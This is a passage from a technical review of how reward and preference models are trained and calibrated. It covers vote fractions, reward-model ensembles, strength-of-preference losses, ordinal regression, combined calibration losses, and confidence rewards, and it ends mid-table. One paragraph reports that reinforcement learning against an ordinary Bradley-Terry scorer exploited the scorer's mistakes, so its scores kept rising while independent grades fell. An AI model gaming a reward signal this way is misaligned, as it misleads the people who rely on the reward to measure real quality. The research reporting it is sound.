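Smoothing limits the damage from memorising. A model that memorises a vote for A now predicts 0.90. For a 70% pair, the expected cross-entropy on a new vote is 0.76 at that prediction, compared with 1.39 at 0.99. But 0.90 is still too high for that pair, and smoothing gives the same 0.90 to a single vote whether the pair is contested or obvious. A vote fraction, unlike a smoothed single vote, contains information about how much people disagree.

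The practical benefit of soft targets is less clear. Geuter and colleagues trained an earlier version of their 31-billion-parameter decision model on hard labels, replacing each soft target with its most likely option. The model scored 84.1 on OpenDecisions, compared with 84.4 with soft targets, and they estimated the change at −0.2 ± 2.1 points. The interval is consistent with a real difference of about two points in either direction, and the hard-label score comes from a single run.

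The experiment is also a weak test for preference data. Most of the questions have one right answer, so rounding the target loses little, and only about 5% of the test questions belong to the groups built to check exact probabilities. Fitting a temperature after training can correct much of the overconfidence that hard labels cause.

### Matching vote fractions with several scorers

Halpern and colleagues use vote fractions to train a group of reward models that disagree in the same proportions as people do. With a single reward model, if A has the higher score and the penalty for drifting from the starting model is weak, reinforcement learning produces a language model that almost always gives A rather than B, even though three people in ten would choose B. With several reward models, a developer can train a language model on each and offer users a range of answers.

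The method therefore counts each reward model as a voter and ignores the size of its score gap. Each one has a weight, and the weights add up to 1. The ensemble's prediction p̂ is the total weight of the reward models that score A above B. An ensemble is ε-pairwise calibrated if

average of (p̂ − q)² over all pairs ≤ ε

Ten equally weighted reward models match the running example exactly if seven of them prefer A. Matching the fraction on each pair is a stricter requirement than ordinary calibration. The earlier model that outputs 0.7 for both a 90% pair and a 50% pair is calibrated, but its pairwise error is 0.04.

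A fairly small ensemble can do well in theory. Suppose a developer picks k annotators at random and has one reward model for each that reproduces that annotator's choices. For any pair, the expected squared error is q(1 − q)/k, where q is the vote fraction, and this is never more than 1/(4k). Some ensemble of 25 reward models must therefore have a mean squared error of 0.01 or less, which means a typical miss of at most 10 percentage points. However, the paper proves that finding a perfect ensemble is NP-hard, so no fast general method is known, even for a single prompt with exactly known vote fractions.

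An ensemble can also represent some cycles that a single scorer can't. If three equally weighted reward models rank the answers A-B-C, B-C-A and C-A-B, two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C and two prefer C to A. The ensemble predicts 0.67 for each comparison, where a Bradley-Terry model predicts 0.50. It can't reach the 0.70 of the earlier example, because no ranking agrees with more than two of the three preferences in the cycle.

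Matching the vote fraction for every pair doesn't determine how annotators rank all the answers. Suppose answers A, B and C each win half their votes against each of the others. Half the annotators might rank them A-B-C and half C-B-A, in which case B is nobody's favourite. Or all six rankings might be equally common, in which case B is the favourite of a third of the annotators. Pairwise votes can't distinguish these two cases, so the reward models don't necessarily correspond to real groups of people.

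Training uses squared error instead of cross-entropy, partly because the definition of pairwise calibration uses it and partly because it suits the way the ensemble grows. The procedure adds one reward model at a time:

1. Train the first reward model by minimising the squared difference between the vote fraction and σ(z), where z is its score gap.
2. For each pair, compute the residual e, which is the vote fraction minus the ensemble's current prediction.
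3. Train a new reward model by minimising (e − σ(z))².
4. Add it to the ensemble, choose new weights for all the members to minimise the squared error on the training data, and return to step 2.

In the running example, the first reward model scores A higher, so the ensemble predicts 1 and the residual is 0.7 − 1 = −0.3. The sigmoid can't go below 0, so the second reward model gets closest to this target by outputting a value near 0, which means scoring B higher. Weights of 0.7 and 0.3 then match the votes. With a target of −0.3, cross-entropy has no lower bound, while squared error can't go below 0.09. The researchers say cross-entropy could work too, but negative residuals would need separate treatment.

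The published formula is flawed because it depends on which answer comes first. When the ensemble already matches the votes, the residual is 0 in either order, so step 3 pushes the new reward model towards whichever answer is listed second. Training on both orders would fix this, because the two targets for A over B would then average 0.5 + e.

Halpern and colleagues built ensembles of eight reward models from Meta's 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 on each of four datasets. The votes came from human annotators in three datasets and from ten existing reward models in the fourth, PersonalLLM. For comparison, they calculated the lowest error that any single reward model could achieve if it also counted as one voter. Such a model has to predict 0 or 1, so it does best by always choosing the majority's answer, which gives a squared error of 0.09 on a pair where 70% of voters prefer the same response.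 On prompts kept out of training, two to four reward models were enough to beat the single-model limit on every dataset, and the gains levelled off at around six. The paper plots the errors without stating their values.

This is a low bar for a model that predicts probabilities. On a 70% pair, always answering 0.5 has a squared error of only 0.04. If m is the share of votes for the less popular answer, the difference between the two errors is m² − (0.5 − m)² = m − 0.25. Always answering 0.5 therefore beats the limit whenever the minority side averages more than a quarter of the votes. It averages 37% in the MultiPref dataset and 26% in HelpSteer2, compared with 24% in PersonalLLM and 16% in Reddit TL;DR. (MultiPref's figure is oddly high, since even four random votes per pair would put only 31% on the smaller side on average.)

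A single reward model can output 0.7 directly if it uses the sigmoid of its score gap, but the experiment doesn't compare the ensemble with such a model. The result supports using several reward models to train several language models, but it doesn't show that an ensemble is the best way to predict how people will vote.

### Using strength of preference

Annotators can also say how much better one answer is. In HelpSteer2-Preference, they marked the better answer as slightly better, better or much better, which Wang and colleagues code as a strength m of 1, 2 or 3. They compared two ways of putting this number into the Bradley-Terry loss. With z as the winner's score minus the loser's, the losses are

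margin loss = −ln σ(z − m)

scaled loss = −m ln σ(z)

The margin loss, which Meta introduced with its Llama 2 models, demands a wider gap when the preference is stronger. The scaled loss, which is new in the Nvidia paper, has the same effect as repeating the pair m times in the data. The paper compares them on eight cases:

| Score gap z | Strength m | Plain loss | Margin loss | Scaled loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
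| 3 | 1 | 0.05 | 0.13 | 0.05 |
| 3 | 3 | 0.05 | 0.69 | 0.15 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.31 | 0.69 | 0.31 |
| 1 | 3 | 0.31 | 2.13 | 0.94 |
| −1 | 1 | 1.31 | 2.13 | 1.31 |
| −1 | 3 | 1.31 | 4.02 | 3.94 |
| −3 | 1 | 3.05 | 4.02 | 3.05 |
| −3 | 3 | 3.05 | 6.00 | 9.15 |

In the fourth row, the model ranks the answers correctly, but the margin loss is still 2.13. Wang and colleagues worry that such a high loss could push the model away from correct predictions. But the gradient for that pair widens the gap in the right direction, so any harm would have to come from its effect on other pairs. Wang and colleagues also expect the scaled loss to be less sensitive to annotators' mistakes, which are more common among slight preferences.

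On RewardBench, the scaled loss (the weighted version in the earlier comparison with rating regression) did best from both starting points:

| Starting model | Plain | Margin | Scaled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct | 91.5 | 91.5 | 92.7 |
| The same model after regression on helpfulness ratings (93.0) | 92.7 | 93.0 | 93.7 |

The differences are small, and each figure is the best of up to four saved versions of the model, chosen by their scores on RewardBench itself. Chatbots trained by direct preference optimization with the same three variants scored 52.8, 52.6 and 52.9 on the Arena Hard benchmark, with margins of error of about 3 points.

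Nvidia later released a larger dataset of 40,476 comparisons that uses the same strength scale. Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) describe it in *HelpSteer3-Preference*. They no longer consider RewardBench useful for evaluating the strongest reward models, whose accuracy on it exceeds 95%, and they note that formatting reveals the right answer to some of its mathematics questions.

In *Beyond Binary Preferences*, Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues (2026) trained three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters on each Nvidia dataset and tested them on RewardBench and the newer RM-Bench. The scaled loss did better than the margin loss in 7 of the 12 comparisons. On the HelpSteer3 data, it did better in all three comparisons on RewardBench but in only one of three on RM-Bench, so its advantage in the original experiment may not hold generally.

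### What strength does to the probabilities

None of these benchmarks measures calibration, and both losses can move the minimum away from the share of people who prefer A. For the margin loss, suppose every vote has the same margin m. The average loss over the votes is

−q ln σ(z − m) − (1 − q) ln σ(−z − m)

where z is now A's score minus B's. Setting the derivative to zero gives

q σ(m − z) = (1 − q) σ(m + z)

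Without a margin, the solution is the log-odds of q. With q = 0.7 and m = 1, it is z = 1.43, which the sigmoid turns into 0.81. The distortion grows with the margin:

| True share q | Prediction, m = 1 | Prediction, m = 2 | Prediction, m = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.6 | 0.68 | 0.80 | 0.91 |
| 0.7 | 0.81 | 0.91 | 0.96 |
| 0.9 | 0.96 | 0.98 | 0.99 |

If the margin is the same for every pair, the developer can recover q by substituting z into the equation. Temperature scaling corrects the gaps only approximately, because it divides them all by the same number. With a margin of 1, the gap is 1.8 times too large for a 60% pair but 1.4 times too large for a 90% pair. If margins vary with the strength of preference, the developer can't use the exact equation for a new pair either, because nobody has rated the strength of preference for that pair.

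The scaled loss leaves the minimum at q if all votes have the same strength. Otherwise the model learns the share of the weight instead of the share of the votes. If seven annotators slightly prefer A (weight 1) and three strongly prefer B (weight 3), the minimum is

7 × 1 / (7 × 1 + 3 × 3) = 7/16 ≈ 0.44

The model ranks B first, although seven people in ten prefer A. If the majority has the strong preferences instead, the model's prediction for A is 21/24, or 0.88. A developer may want intense preferences to count for more, but the output is then no longer a forecast of how people will vote.

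Strength ratings also depend on how annotators use the scale. In HelpSteer3, annotators most often rated one answer "better" on general, science and coding prompts, while their ratings on multilingual prompts clustered around no overall preference. Wang and colleagues suggest one explanation is that a different company managed the multilingual annotators. If so, the training weights partly reflect how each company instructs its staff.

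Some developers instead convert each strength level into a fixed soft target. Afsharrad and colleagues describe a version that uses 0.95 for "significantly better", 0.85 for "better", 0.75 for "slightly better" and 0.65 for "negligibly better". This treats the strength of a preference as if it were the share of people who hold it. If everyone finds A negligibly better, the target is 0.65, even though all of them prefer A. If seven people find A negligibly better and three find B significantly better, the average target for A is 0.47, even though 70% of them prefer A.

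The way Nvidia prepared the HelpSteer2 comparisons adds a further distortion. The researchers dropped pairs with wide disagreement or no overall preference, and they averaged only the three most similar ratings for each pair. The remaining pairs have one winner each and few signs of disagreement, much like majority labels. This preparation improved accuracy, and in a separate test, the RewardBench score fell from 93.7 to 92.7 when Wang and colleagues put the widely disputed pairs back. But a model needs those pairs to learn when people disagree.

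### Learning strength levels together with the scores

Instead of fixing margins or weights by hand, Afsharrad and colleagues treat the strength rating as the thing to predict. They use ordinal regression, a standard statistical method for ordered categories. The model scores each answer separately and also learns thresholds that divide the line of possible score gaps into strength levels. In the symmetric version, which generally did best, three thresholds t₁ < t₂ < t₃ serve both directions. The probability that an annotator prefers the first answer by at least level k is

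σ(z − t_k)

and for the second answer it is σ(−z − t_k). The probability of a particular level is the difference between two neighbouring values, and training minimises the negative logarithm of the probability given to the observed level.

For example, with thresholds of 0.5, 1.5 and 3 and a score gap of 1, the model gives the first answer a 12% chance of being much better, 26% of being better and 24% of being slightly better. A tie has a 20% chance, and the second answer has an 18% chance of winning at any strength. The first answer therefore wins 62% of the time, or 77% if ties are left out. Applying the plain sigmoid to the gap would give 73%, which differs from both figures.

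With thresholds, the gaps between scores can again grow without limit. If the score gap for every training pair falls in the interval for its label, multiplying all the scores and thresholds by the same number greater than 1 lowers the loss. The researchers prevent this by penalizing the squared thresholds, so the model's confidence depends partly on how strong a penalty they choose.

They tested whether learning the thresholds during training matters. For comparison, they trained models with the three older losses and fitted thresholds afterwards. The results are for 448 HelpSteer2 comparisons kept out of training:

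| Training loss | Thresholds | Exact level | Within one level | Average error in levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scaled | Fitted afterwards | 10.9% | 37.1% | 2.67 |
| Margin | Fitted afterwards | 16.1% | 48.7% | 2.18 |
| Fixed soft targets | Fitted afterwards | 12.9% | 47.8% | 1.73 |
| Ordinal | Learned with the scores | 29.7% | 72.5% | 1.06 |

The paper also reports about 55% exact matches and 85% within one level, but those figures come from HelpSteer3 validation data. The researchers used validation results to choose which version of a model to keep.

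The ordinal model is clearly ahead, but the comparison exaggerates its advantage. In HelpSteer2-Preference as a whole, 22% of pairs have no overall preference and another 33% have a slight one. Always answering "tie" would be exactly right about 22% of the time and within one level about 55% of the time, which is better than the models trained with any of the three older losses.

The results were probably poor because the researchers fitted the thresholds on the training data. After five passes through a small dataset, a model probably produces much larger score gaps on training pairs than on new pairs, so the thresholds don't transfer. The margin model was within one level on 77.8% of training pairs but only 48.7% of test pairs. Fitting the thresholds on held-out comparisons, as developers do with a temperature, would be a fairer test.

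The ordinal model beat all three older losses at choosing the better answer in 7 of 12 comparisons across models, datasets and benchmarks. Precise strength labels may contribute little to this. Randomly moving every training label up or down by one level gave an average RewardBench score of 84.6%, compared with 84.3% for the original labels. Replacing half the labels with completely random ones lowered the score to 75.7%.

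Afsharrad and colleagues also describe the ordinal model as better calibrated, because its mistakes on RewardBench were smaller. When the plain Bradley-Terry model ranked a pair wrongly, its score gap in favour of the wrong answer averaged 3.8, compared with 0.5 for the ordinal model. A gap of 3.8 corresponds to 98% confidence, so the plain model was badly overconfident on those pairs. But the penalty on the thresholds also keeps the ordinal model's scores small, and dividing the plain model's gaps by a temperature would shrink its mistakes too. In this comparison, they neither applied that correction nor measured calibration error.

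## Adding losses together and what it does to calibration

Ordinal regression with a penalty on the thresholds is one of many methods that minimise a sum of two losses. The sum is a main loss plus λ times a second term, where the developer chooses λ. The effect on the predicted probabilities depends mainly on whether the second term has its minimum at q, the share of annotators who prefer the first answer. If it does, the sum has its minimum there too. If it doesn't, the sum usually has its minimum between q and the second term's minimum, and more data won't bring the prediction back to q.

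### Cross-entropy plus Brier loss

Cross-entropy and the Brier loss are both proper, so their sum is proper for any positive λ. Adding the two gradients for the score gap gives

dL/dz = (p − q) + 2λ(p − q)p(1 − p) = (p − q)(1 + 2λp(1 − p))

The second factor is never below 1, so the sum moves every prediction in the same direction as cross-entropy does. Only the size of the step changes. With λ = 1 and a vote for the first answer, the gradients are:

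| Prediction p | Cross-entropy gradient | Gradient of the sum | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | −0.99 | −1.01 | 2% |
| 0.10 | −0.90 | −1.06 | 18% |
| 0.50 | −0.50 | −0.75 | 50% |
| 0.70 | −0.30 | −0.43 | 42% |
| 0.90 | −0.10 | −0.12 | 18% |
| 0.99 | −0.01 | −0.01 | 2% |

Pairs on which the model is undecided gain up to 50% in weight, while pairs on which it is confident gain almost nothing, whether it is right or wrong. (For a Brier loss that adds up the squared errors for both outcomes, the same λ counts double and the largest gain is 100%.)

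With unlimited data and a network that can fit every pair, the sum and plain cross-entropy therefore produce the same probabilities. The sum can improve calibration only when data or training is limited, or when the model can't output q for every pair.

Adding the Brier loss to cross-entropy doesn't prevent the overconfidence that comes from memorising single votes. In the earlier calculation of 10,000 updates on one recorded vote, the predicted probability reaches 0.999 with the sum, the same as with cross-entropy alone, because the cross-entropy gradient remains when the Brier gradient has nearly vanished. The sum is faster early in training, reaching 0.90 after about 78 updates instead of the 102 needed with cross-entropy alone.

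Mistaken votes lose some influence under the combined loss. A vote to which the model assigns a probability of 0.01 has about 1.3 times the gradient of an undecided pair, compared with 2 times under cross-entropy and 0.08 times under the Brier loss. Raising λ to 10 reduces the ratio to 0.4, so a developer who wants to limit the influence of mistaken votes needs a large λ.

When a model has limited flexibility, such as only one score per answer, adding the losses can break the exact match between average predicted and actual win rates that cross-entropy guarantees. In the earlier example where a Borda ranking went against a majority, the sum with λ = 1 gives probabilities of 0.42, 0.69 and 0.76, which lie between the values for the separate losses. Answer B's average predicted chance of winning is then 66.9%, while its actual win rate is 67.5%.

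These calculations don't predict a large change at λ = 1, or even a consistent direction. A fair experiment would also have to tune the learning rate for each loss, because increasing the gradient on undecided pairs by half is similar to taking larger steps early in training.

One argument for the Brier loss is that it limits calibration error. *Bag of Tricks for In-Distribution Calibration of Pretrained Transformers* (2023) describes it as an upper bound on that error, since calibration error is one component of the loss. But the bound can be very loose. For the bold model in the earlier table of ten pairs, the Brier loss was 0.198 and the calibration component only 0.015. Cross-entropy splits the same way, and its calibration component is always at least twice as large as the Brier loss's, so it already penalises miscalibration.

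In *this-that-model-1.0*, Cheng, Dai and Sun (2026) describe training a decision model with 1.88 billion parameters on a weighted average of cross-entropy and the Brier loss. They chose the Brier loss partly because its penalty for a rare confident error is bounded. The mixture's penalty is still unbounded because it includes cross-entropy.

Their most relevant test uses a simulated environment that sometimes replaces the chosen action with a random one. The exact probability of a safe move is known, but each training question shows only one outcome, much as a preference dataset shows only one vote. The model's mean squared distance from the true probability was 0.025, compared with 0.096 for always predicting the average.

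This is a good result, but it can't be attributed to the mixture. Cheng and colleagues don't give the weights or compare the mixture with either loss alone. For observed outcomes like these, they also describe a separate objective based only on the Brier loss. It uses 32 answers sampled from the model's distribution, rewarding answers that match the outcome and penalizing answers that match each other.

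No published experiment appears to compare the mixture with plain cross-entropy on preference pairs. Halpern and colleagues come close in their work on vote fractions, but they replace cross-entropy with squared error instead of adding the two.

### Second terms that change the answer

Other common additions restrain confidence by moving the minimum away from q. The simplest is an entropy penalty, which *Bag of Tricks* describes as an addition to either cross-entropy or the Brier loss. Entropy is highest when a prediction is 0.5, so subtracting β times the entropy from the loss rewards caution. With cross-entropy, the gradient for the score gap becomes

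p − q + βzp(1 − p)

At p = q, the last term still pulls the gap towards zero. With β = 0.1, the model therefore predicts 0.68 for a 70% pair. For a single memorised vote, the gap now stops growing, but only at about 10, which corresponds to a probability of 0.99995.

Hui, Belkin and Wright (2023), in *Cut your Losses with Squentropy*, add a squared error to cross-entropy, and the name makes the method sound like the sum of two proper losses discussed above. The squared error applies to the network's raw outputs, however, and only to those for the wrong classes. With C classes, raw outputs f and observed class y, the loss is

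−ln p_y + (1 / (C − 1)) × sum of f_j² over all classes j other than y

Cross-entropy can raise the probability of the right class by raising that class's output or lowering the others. The squared term holds the other outputs near zero, so training has to raise the right one. With 100 classes and all wrong outputs at zero, the right output has to reach 9.2 for a probability of 0.99. With two classes, it only has to reach 4.6. Training that stops after a fixed time therefore tends to leave predicted probabilities further from 1, which is how Hui and colleagues explain the method's better calibration.

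For a preference model, take one output for each answer, so that the score gap is z = f_A − f_B. A vote for A adds f_B² to the cross-entropy, and a vote for B adds f_A². Averaging over the votes and setting both derivatives to zero gives

p = q − 2q(1 − q)z

At q = 0.7, the solution is a gap of 0.30 and a prediction of 0.57. More data would not correct this.

Focal loss takes a different form but has a similar effect. It multiplies the cross-entropy for each vote by (1 − p_y)^γ, where p_y is the probability given to the observed vote and γ is often 2. With γ = 2, a vote predicted at 0.5 keeps a quarter of its loss and one predicted at 0.9 keeps a hundredth, so training concentrates on votes the model predicts badly. For γ of at least 1, (1 − p_y)^γ is at least 1 − γp_y, so the focal loss is at least the cross-entropy minus γ times the entropy. Minimising the focal loss therefore minimises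 an upper bound on cross-entropy with a strong entropy penalty.

The predictions at the minimum differ considerably:

| True share q | Cross-entropy plus Brier | Entropy penalty, β = 0.1 | Squentropy | Focal loss, γ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.68 | 0.57 | 0.58 |
| 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.88 | 0.73 | 0.69 |
| 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.94 | 0.85 |
| 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The last row also applies to a vote the model has memorised. All four losses eventually bring the model to certainty or very close to it, so any protection from the last three comes from getting there more slowly. But they also make the model underconfident about pairs on which the data do record disagreement.

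A fitted temperature can correct most of the miscalibration from focal loss. In every row of the table with a finite gap, the true score gap is about 2.7 times the gap that focal loss produces, so a temperature of 0.37 restores the right probabilities almost exactly. Squentropy is harder to correct because the ratio falls from 2.8 for a 70% pair to 1.7 for a 99% pair.

In its original experiments, squentropy was compared with cross-entropy alone and squared error alone on language, speech and computer vision tasks. It had the best or equal best accuracy in 24 of 34 results, each averaged over five runs. It also had the lowest ECE in 26 of the 32 results for which Hui and colleagues could compute it. On 121 small tabular datasets, it beat cross-entropy on accuracy in 94 and on calibration in 83. Most of the runs used settings tuned for cross-entropy, which makes the accuracy results more impressive.

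The largest improvements came on tasks with many classes. On a subset of the image dataset CIFAR-100, the ECE fell from 0.403 with cross-entropy to 0.188. The average ECE fell less, from 0.067 to 0.052, across the ten language results with only two classes, which are closer to preference prediction.

These errors are for the models' raw probabilities, so the comparison doesn't show whether a fitted temperature would have helped cross-entropy as much. Hui and colleagues expect combining squentropy with temperature scaling to help further. The tasks also have one right label per example, so they barely test the case in the table where 70% of people agree.

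Their results for squared error alone show that an ECE can be very misleading when the conversion to probabilities is wrong. On handwritten digits, a network trained with squared error was 97.7% accurate but had an ECE of 0.750. Even when the network's outputs are ideal, 1 for the right digit and 0 for the other nine, a softmax gives the right digit a probability of only 0.23. This accounts for nearly all of the reported ECE.

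### Penalties built from calibration error

Another approach adds the calibration error itself to the loss. Ordinary ECE is unsuitable for this because it assigns each prediction to exactly one bin, so the error can jump when a tiny change moves a prediction into the next bin. In 2021, Karandikar and colleagues proposed soft bins, in which each prediction belongs partly to several bins, with the largest share in the nearest. The resulting soft-binned ECE changes smoothly enough for gradient training.

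Kumar, Sarawagi and Jain had already avoided bins altogether in 2018 with the maximum mean calibration error (MMCE). Applied to the first answer's probability, its square is

average over all i and j of (y_i − p_i)(y_j − p_j)k(p_i, p_j)

where k is a weight that is 1 when two predictions are equal and shrinks as they move apart. If similar predictions are wrong in the same direction, the products are positive and the penalty grows. If their errors go in opposite directions, they cancel. Take ten votes on a 70% pair, seven of them for A. A prediction of 0.7 gives seven errors of 0.3 and three of −0.7, which sum to zero, so the MMCE is 0. A prediction of 0.9 gives an average error of −0.2 and an MMCE of 0.2.

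With unlimited data, neither penalty moves the minimum, because a model that outputs q for every pair minimises the cross-entropy and has no calibration error. But *Know What You Don't Know* (2025) points out that binned measures are also zero for a model that always returns the dataset's average. A very large λ is therefore risky, since only the cross-entropy term is lower for a model that can tell pairs apart.

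Small batches cause a second problem. If a bin holds three votes on 70% pairs, their average will differ from 0.70 by 0.21 on average through chance alone, and training adjusts the model to fit this noise. With only one vote per bin, the penalty is the distance between p and y, which is the absolute error from the start of the report and pushes the prediction for a 70% pair towards certainty.

Both penalties also fail when the model memorises its training votes. A model that predicts 1 for every recorded winner matches those votes perfectly, so its calibration error on them is zero, and a penalty computed on them has no effect just when the developer needs it. Computing the penalty on held-out votes would avoid this, but fitting a temperature to those votes is simpler.

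### A direct comparison of losses

Geuter and colleagues tested most of these losses in October 2026 as part of their work on decision models. They froze the language model Qwen3.5-4B and trained only a linear head, which turns the model's internal state into one score per option. They started each head from the model's own weights for the answer letters and trained it for up to 3,000 steps in batches of 8,192 questions, stopping early based on the validation loss.

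The mixed target used by Geuter and colleagues replaces each label with a weighted average of the label and the untrained model's probabilities, with weight α on the label. Their expected-utility objective gives the head an extra "abstain" option. A correct answer scores 1, a wrong one scores −r and abstaining scores 0, so with r = 3, it is best to answer only when the probability of being right is at least 0.75. They averaged this objective with cross-entropy and ignored the "abstain" option when testing.

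They measured accuracy on seven public decision datasets with 9,212 questions in total, and ECE on the six with a single right label per question. The last column shows the ECE after fitting one temperature to each run's validation predictions:

| Loss | Runs | Accuracy | Raw ECE | ECE after scaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 1 | 76.8% | 0.109 | 0.096 |
| Cross-entropy | 3 | 78.5% | 0.092 | 0.092 |
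| Brier loss | 1 | 79.6% | 0.093 | 0.094 |
| Focal loss, γ = 2 | 1 | 76.3% | 0.193 | 0.099 |
| Cross-entropy + 0.1 × soft-binned ECE | 1 | 78.4% | 0.093 | 0.095 |
| Cross-entropy + 0.3 × soft-binned ECE | 3 | 78.5% | 0.089 | 0.090 |
| Cross-entropy + 1 × soft-binned ECE | 1 | 78.3% | 0.102 | 0.097 |
| Cross-entropy + 3 × soft-binned ECE | 1 | 78.4% | 0.113 | 0.118 |
| Cross-entropy + 0.5 × MMCE | 1 | 78.6% | 0.090 | 0.091 |
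| Cross-entropy + 2 × MMCE | 1 | 78.8% | 0.086 | 0.086 |
| Mixed target, α = 0.5 | 1 | 78.4% | 0.083 | 0.082 |
| Mixed target, α = 0.8 | 1 | 79.1% | 0.088 | 0.088 |
| Expected utility, r = 1 | 1 | 79.1% | 0.094 | 0.094 |
| Expected utility, r = 3 | 3 | 79.4% | 0.076 | 0.094 |

After temperature scaling of every model, no loss lowered the ECE by more than 0.01 compared with cross-entropy. The expected-utility objective with r = 3 had the best calibration before scaling, but its advantage disappeared afterward. Its accuracy was 0.9 ± 0.9 points above cross-entropy's. The Brier loss had the highest accuracy, 1.1 ± 1.3 points above cross-entropy's, but with only one run, this difference could be due to chance.

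Focal loss behaved much as the calculation above predicts. Its raw ECE was at least twice that of every other trained head except the one with the strongest soft-binned penalty, and fitting a single temperature removed about half of it. The heaviest penalty on soft-binned ECE produced the second-worst calibration among the trained heads, even though it was meant to reduce calibration error. Noise within the bins is an unlikely cause with batches of 8,192. The penalty may have made the head fit the training questions in a way that didn't carry over to the test datasets.

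The experiment is a limited guide to preference models. Only three of the 13 trained versions had more than one run. The questions include choices among many options as well as pairs. The six datasets used for ECE have one right answer per question, so none of the errors measure how well a model predicts disagreement among people. The experiment also didn't test cross-entropy plus the Brier loss.

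Freezing the language model matters most. A linear layer has little capacity to memorise hundreds of thousands of questions, and fitting a temperature to the cross-entropy head left its ECE at 0.092, so there was little general overconfidence for another loss to prevent. Training the whole network on single votes could give a different result.

A smaller test with the frozen model Qwen3.6-27B gave less uniform results. After scaling, the ECE was 0.081 with cross-entropy, 0.071 with a mixed target and 0.063 with expected utility. However, the expected-utility run used a differently built head, and all three trained heads were slightly less accurate than the untrained model. Geuter and colleagues also tried expected utility while training weights added throughout Gemma 4 31B. When they mixed it with cross-entropy, the model scored 83.7 or 84.8 on their OpenDecisions test, depending on r. That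 was about the same as three ordinary runs, which scored from 83.8 to 85.3. Without cross-entropy, the model scored 81.2. They still think building calibration into the training loss could help, but these results offer little support for that.

Evidence from a fully trained network comes from Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*. They trained 7-billion-parameter classifiers to predict whether another model's answers were correct, some with cross-entropy and others with the Brier loss. This is again a comparison of the two losses used separately:

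| Training questions | Test questions | ECE, cross-entropy | ECE, Brier loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA (questions about several texts) | HotpotQA | 0.07 | 0.09 |
| HotpotQA | Six other datasets | 0.24 | 0.33 |
| Mathematics | Mathematics | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Mathematics | Five other datasets | 0.33 | 0.27 |

Neither loss is consistently better. Changing the kind of question increases the error far more than changing the loss does.

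### Training on comparisons and ratings together

A sum can also combine losses on different outputs. In *Bradley–Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025) describe SMORM, which attaches two linear heads to one language model. The first head scores each answer and is trained on comparisons using the Bradley-Terry loss. The second predicts ratings for qualities such as helpfulness and correctness and is trained using squared error. Training minimises the sum of the two losses, and the two kinds of data don't have to cover the same answers.

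The ratings never enter the first head's loss, so they can pull its probabilities away from q only through the network that both heads share. *Reference-Free Image Quality Assessment for Virtual Try-On via Human Feedback* (2026) combines the losses more tightly to judge pictures of people in digitally fitted clothes. Each picture gets a single score that has to match the human rating, and the difference between two scores, divided by a temperature, has to act as the log-odds of a preference. If ratings and preferences don't follow that fixed relationship, the scores can't minimize both losses at once.

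Zhang and colleagues support their method with a bound that relates errors in scores to errors in preference probabilities. The slope of the sigmoid is never more than 1/4, so an error in the score gap changes the probability by at most a quarter of that error. If MSE is the mean squared error of the scores, their lemma states that

average error in probability ≤ (1/4) × √(2 × MSE)

The lemma's limit depends on a condition missing from its statement. The factor of 2 is right if the errors for the two answers are uncorrelated, but errors in opposite directions add up. Suppose the true score gap is −0.5 and the model scores A 0.5 too high and B 0.5 too low. The predicted gap is then +0.5, and the probability changes from 0.38 to 0.62, an error of 0.24. The MSE is 0.25, so the stated limit is only 0.18. Replacing the right-hand side with half the square root of the MSE gives a limit of 0.25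 here, and that limit always holds.

The bound also concerns the distance from the true preference score, which nobody observes, rather than from human ratings. A second result is that joint training lowers the MSE of both heads when there is a lot of data. The reasoning is that both datasets help estimate the shared network, so the estimate varies less. This argument relies on the same shared parameters being right for both tasks, and it doesn't bound calibration error at realistic dataset sizes.

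In the experiments, joint training improved accuracy on RewardBench. The first two rows give results for the comparison head and the others for the average of the predicted ratings:

| Model | Data | One loss | Both losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2B | 40,000 comparisons, HelpSteer2 ratings | 64.2 | 71.0 |
| Gemma 2B | 400,000 comparisons, UltraFeedback ratings | 68.2 | 72.8 |
| Gemma 2B | 40,000 comparisons, HelpSteer2 ratings | 55.8 | 65.4 |
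| Gemma 2B | 400,000 comparisons, UltraFeedback ratings | 50.6 | 63.6 |
| Mistral 7B | 40,000 comparisons, HelpSteer2 ratings | 66.0 | 79.9 |
| Mistral 7B | 400,000 comparisons, UltraFeedback ratings | 76.3 | 80.7 |

The joint models were trained on both datasets, while each single-loss model was trained on one, so some or all of the gain may come from the additional data. A useful control would be to convert the ratings into extra comparisons and train with Bradley-Terry alone. Most of the comparison head's improvement with the smaller dataset came from safety questions, where its score rose from 66.2 to 81.1.

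Zhang and colleagues also used the scorers to train and select chatbot answers, then graded the results with a larger reward model. With an ordinary Bradley-Terry scorer, the grades eventually fell in some tests while the scorer's own scores kept rising, a sign that training and selection were exploiting the scorer's mistakes. With joint training, the grades kept improving. This is useful for reinforcement learning, but the grades measure the quality of the answers, not whether a score gap of 0.85 means that 70% of people prefer the higher-scoring answer.

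A combined loss doesn't always work better than one of its parts alone. *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* (2024) trains a reward model to prefer good answers that express high confidence and bad answers that express low confidence. It also tests adding the ordinary preference loss. The reward model trained on both losses separated good from bad answers about as well as the one trained on the confidence loss alone, and chatbots trained with it stated their confidence no more accurately. Training started from an existing reward model that had already learned the ordinary preferences, so the model had little to learn from the added loss.

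### Rewards for being right and for being calibrated

In reinforcement learning, adding a proper loss can do harm even though the loss is proper. Damani and colleagues trained a language model to answer questions and state its confidence p in each answer. The reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, minus the Brier loss on the stated confidence. Let q now be the chance that an answer is correct. Honest confidence is still the best choice for any given answer, and the expected reward is then

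q − q(1 − q) = q²

This increases with q, so the model does best by giving the answer most likely to be correct. With log loss in place of the Brier loss, the expected reward for honest confidence is q minus the entropy, which is no longer always increasing:

| Chance of a correct answer | Expected reward with Brier loss | Expected reward with log loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 0.01 | −0.23 |
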